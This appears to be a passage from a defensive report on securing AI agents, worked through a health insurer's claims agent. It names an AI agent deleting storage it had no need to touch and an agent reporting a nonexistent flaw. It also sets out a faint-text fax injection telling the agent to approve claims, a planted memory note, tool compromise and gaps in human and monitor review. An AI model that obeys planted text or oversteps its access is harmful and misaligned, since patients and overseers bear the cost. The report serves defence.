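The first row of the next table covers any harm caused by text that an outsider planted. The other rows cover harm that occurs without such text, so a leak like EchoLeak counts only in the first row. A control is marked "main" if a company can build its defence around it, "partial" if it helps but leaves too much risk to rely on alone, and "none" if it has no real effect. The marks are judgements based on the eight cases.

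| Risk | Input filter | Model training | Separation of untrusted text | Redaction | Access limits | Limits on outgoing data | Action check | Human approval | Audit across decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Partial | Partial | Main | Partial | Partial | Partial | Main | Partial | Partial |
| Exposure of personal and health data | None | Partial | None | Main | Main | Main | Partial | Partial | Partial |
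| Biased decisions | None | Partial | None | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | Main |
| Harmful actions nobody checked | None | Partial | None | None | Main | None | Main | Partial | Partial |

The input filter helps with only one of the four risks, and only partly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six national cyber security agencies, similarly describes input controls as a partial remedy.

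The mark for separation assumes a design like CaMeL or FIDES. Bousetouane notes that delimiters around an email within the same context are not a complete security boundary. Even strict separation lets false values through, such as an attacker's address in place of Bob's, so the action check is also a main control in the first row.

Access limits are a main control against an agent's mistakes but only a partial one against prompt injection. PocketOS's agent had no need to delete storage, so a token without that permission would not have hindered its work. But an attacker can misuse the permissions an agent does need, such as the ability to pay refunds.

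Data exposure has three main controls, each of which stops a leak the others cannot. Redaction hides patient details in a clinic note from the companies that process it. Access limits keep a forgotten salary file out of the AI's answers, and verifying recipients can keep a candidate's background check out of an update to the hiring manager.

Human approval helps with every risk but is not the main control for any of them, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The six agencies give approval more weight and want a person to agree before any high-impact action, which is practical only if there are few such actions.

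An action check has no effect on bias, because code can confirm that a refusal cites a genuine rule but not that the agent applies the rule equally to everyone. Redaction gets a partial mark because removing names can help, although the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment still responded to applicants' colleges.

Delayed deletion and separate backups have no column because they don't prevent harmful actions. They still matter, and the agencies advise companies to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency until methods for securing agents mature.

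### One insurance claim, four failures

Suppose a health insurer's AI agent handles 2,000 faxed referrals from clinics a day. It reads each one, looks up the patient, recommends approving or refusing the treatment, and writes the result to the claims system.

The first failure is a planted instruction. Someone at a scanning centre, which is paid for each scan, adds faint text to a fax telling the agent to approve the request. The input filter checks the fax first, but it may inspect only text, while the agent's model processes the fax as an image. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a software security vendor, describes instructions hidden in images as an increasingly practical attack with few defences. The insurer can close this gap by converting every fax to text and giving the agent only that text. If the converter misses the faint lettering, the agent won't receive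 it either.

If the filter misses the instruction, the next control is separation. A model without tools reads the fax and fills in four fields: the member number, the clinic's number, the diagnosis code and the procedure code. An instruction to approve the request doesn't fit in any of these fields, but a false diagnosis code would, so ordinary software should check that code against the patient's record.

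The second failure exposes a patient's data without any attack. One digit of the member number is blurred, so the agent searches by name and finds two patients called Maria Lopez. It then mentions the wrong woman's psychiatric medication in a letter to the clinic. The first control should be an access limit. The lookup tool could require a matching member number and date of birth, and return one record or none. If the agent can search freely, code can still check, before the letter goes out, that every record the agent used belongs to the patient named in the claim.

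The lookup tool has to check permission for every request. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer support agent relies on permissions that the software checked only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can use account functions that should have required a new check.

The third failure is a biased pattern. The agent recommends refusing 20% of requests from one district and 10% from another because clinics in the first write shorter referrals. If the districts differ in ethnic make-up, refusal rates will also differ between ethnic groups. Each refusal can look reasonable on its own because the referral lacks information. Controls that examine one request at a time therefore can't detect the pattern. The audit is the first control that can, and it happens only after many patients have received a decision.

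The insurer also has to choose the right measure. The approval rates are 80% and 90%, so the adverse impact ratio is

80% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.89,

which passes the four-fifths guideline used in hiring. Yet patients in the first district are twice as likely to get a refusal. An audit should report both comparisons.

The fourth failure is a harmful action. A patient has two open claims, one for a knee scan and one for chemotherapy. The agent correctly decides to refuse the scan but writes the refusal to the chemotherapy claim. An action check can catch this first if code compares the procedure on the fax with the procedure on the claim and blocks the mismatch. An access limit can be a second barrier if the agent's account can save a draft but cannot close a claim or send a letter.

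### Where controls conflict

The insurer cannot simply switch on every control at full strength, because some of them get in each other's way.

Removing patients' ages, ethnicity and addresses protects their privacy and takes away some obvious grounds for bias. It also removes the data an auditor needs to find the bias that remains. An auditor with only a Safe Harbor version of the claims, for example, could not compare the two districts.

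As with job applicants, the insurer can keep these details in a separate file for audits. That file is sensitive too, so the insurer has to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it. An outside auditor would need a contract under HIPAA or a dataset that an expert had found safe to share.

Logs create a similar conflict. The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, use of memory, the model's reasoning and the actions taken. These records help an investigator learn why the agent refused a claim. But if each referral takes eight tool calls and the software saves the full context after each one, it writes 16,000 entries a day, and one patient's diagnosis may appear in eight of them. The insurer then has a second store of PHI, possibly with weaker protection than the first.

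A smaller log could record which version of a record the agent opened, which rule it applied and what it changed. An investigator with the right permissions could then retrieve the medical details from the claims system. This works only if the claims system keeps old versions of its records, because otherwise the investigator would see the current version, not the one the agent read. The insurer might keep the full text for only 30 days, to investigate recent faults.

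The rules for deleting logs also conflict. The agencies say a person should approve any request to delete log entries, since an attacker may want to remove evidence, but protecting privacy requires regular deletion. A person can approve the 30-day schedule once and have separate software carry it out, so that neither the agent nor someone who controls it can delete an entry early.

Human reviewers have less time for each decision when they must check more of them. If the agent processes 2,000 referrals a day and recommends refusing 15%, there are 300 refusals to check. Three reviewers working eight hours each would have 4.8 minutes for each refusal, but only 43 seconds per referral if they also had to check every approval.

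Reviewers who check only refusals would not see the claim with text hidden in the fax, because that text was meant to produce an approval. The insurer could have them also check 60 approvals a day, some chosen for their cost and some at random, which would still leave four minutes for each review.

Extra monitoring can also spread private data. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check each other. If an outside company runs one of them and receives the referrals, it handles PHI and needs a contract. The insurer can share less private data by sending the monitor only record numbers and actions, but a monitor with less information will miss more mistakes.

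### OWASP's lists and the four risks

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes two lists that companies can use to check for risks beyond these four. Its list for language-model applications covers models that form part of a larger program. In December 2025, it released a separate list for agents, which covers models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions (OWASP, 2025).

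SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the current order of OWASP's LLM list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describe entries on OWASP's agent list. The table matches entries from both lists to the four risks and shows each entry's position in brackets.

| Risk | Language-model applications, 2026 | Agents |
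|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack (1) |
| Exposure of personal and health data | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8), improper output handling (10) | No entry of its own |
| Biased decisions | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
| Harmful actions nobody checked | Excessive agency (3), misinformation (7) | Tool misuse (2), identity and privilege abuse (3), unexpected code execution (5) |
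| Outside the four | Supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5), unbounded consumption (6), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Supply chain (4), memory and context poisoning (6), insecure communication between agents (7), cascading failures (8), exploitation of people's trust (9), rogue agents (10) |

The four risks match OWASP's entries only loosely because the risks are harms, while OWASP often lists causes. EchoLeak fits three entries on the 2026 list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. Improper output handling, which explicitly includes images that load automatically, is last on the list. A company that addressed only the first five entries could therefore miss it, even though it was the part of EchoLeak that was easiest to fix.

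The ranking also depends on how OWASP weighted its evidence. According to Invicti, a practitioner vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking. The rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

OWASP attributes that gap to a "defense effect": companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be part of the explanation, but the low count doesn't establish that the defences work, because it would also be low if few attackers were trying or if victims seldom noticed. Google's search of the web found mostly pranks and crude attempts, which suggests that a shortage of capable attackers is part of the reason.

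Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. Invicti gives the example of an agent that reports a nonexistent security flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. Air Canada's chatbot caused a loss in a similar way. The action checks in the fourth row apply when an agent acts on its own false statement, but a customer may also rely on the statement before any tool call.

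Excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power or independence, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says companies should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. His advice fits the evidence from CaMeL and PocketOS. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs. Several of the project's sponsors sell agent security, so they benefit from the attention the lists attract.

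Neither list has an entry for biased decisions, because OWASP catalogues security risks. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, so they would not include the insurer's two refusal rates unless someone treated the bias as one. A company that uses a security checklist to buy guardrails could therefore satisfy every item and still reject older applicants unfairly.

### NIST and the national agencies

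NIST has not yet finished a set of controls for agents. NIST (2026) released a draft on November 9 that classifies attacks on agents and the measures against them, and the public can comment until December 18. The draft should give companies and vendors a common vocabulary. But a classification of attacks does not naturally cover an accident like the one at PocketOS.

A second NIST project will adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists proposed versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order now requires federal agencies to use that term for AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), the volume on agents is the last of five, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. The project aims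 to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so other rules may have to cover bias here too.

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is more complete. It groups the risks of agents under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Like OWASP, the agencies mostly sort risks by cause. The PocketOS incident would fall under privileges because of its token and under behaviour because of the agent's guess about the staging environment.

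Accountability does not correspond directly to any of the four risks. If one agent reads the insurer's faxes, another retrieves records and a third recommends a decision, a wrong refusal may result from several small errors, each recorded in a different log. The agencies recommend a single audit record of everything the agents send each other, and want the company to decide in advance who is responsible for mistakes. Their guidance mentions bias only briefly.

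The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The insurer's agent meets neither condition, because it reads medical records and a wrong refusal can delay treatment. Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents into four tiers by the harm a failure could cause, and they put healthcare in the highest tier because the harm may be irreversible. Copilot would also have trouble meeting the agencies' standard, because it reads confidential mail.

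The insurer could limit the agent to collecting documents and pointing out missing ones, and leave every decision to its staff. The agencies suggest expanding an agent's powers in stages as tests justify it, and withdrawing them after failures. The insurer might first let the agent approve cheap, routine scans but never let it refuse anything. The audit would still matter, because patients whose requests the agent didn't approve would wait longer.

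The agencies list dozens of measures but publish no test results, so a company cannot tell from the guidance which ones work best. They suggest, for example, having a second agent check new tasks against company policy. Claude Code's auto mode, which does something similar, still missed some harmful actions.

### Poisoned memory and compromised tools

The two most important risks missing from the list of four are false information in an agent's memory and tools that an attacker controls. Both can lead to the harms already on the list, but controls that work against a single malicious message don't stop them.

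An attack can persist in an agent's memory after the original message is gone. Suppose the hidden text in the scanning centre's fax makes the agent save a note that this centre's requests have prior approval. Later faxes from the centre are ordinary, so an input filter finds nothing in them. The agent still approves the requests because of its own note, which now looks like the insurer's information. Invicti warns that text planted in a document collection can likewise affect every later answer that draws on it.

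Separation protects against this only if the software also records where each memory came from. A note based on a fax should stay untrusted, however long the agent keeps it. The insurer could even prevent the agent from saving anything it learned from outside text, since a claims agent has little need for such memories. The insurer also needs a way to find and delete every note that came from a particular fax. An audit may be the first control to detect this attack, because the scanning centre's approval rate would rise suddenly.

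A compromised tool can be worse because other controls may depend on it. In another scenario from the agencies' guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

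The insurer faces the same danger if an attacker controls the program that converts faxes to text. The attacker could then change a procedure code before the text reaches any filter or model. A check that compares the claim with the converted fax would pass, because both contain the false code. The check needs a source that the attacker does not control, such as the original image read by a different program or the clinic's own record of the request.

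The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and regular checks that each is still secure. They also warn of malicious tools with names similar to genuine ones, and of persuasive descriptions that make an agent more likely to choose a tool. An approved list helps with both problems, but not with an attacker who breaks into the supplier of a listed tool. To limit the damage, the insurer can give each tool its own credential, so that the fax converter can read incoming faxes but has no access to the claims system.
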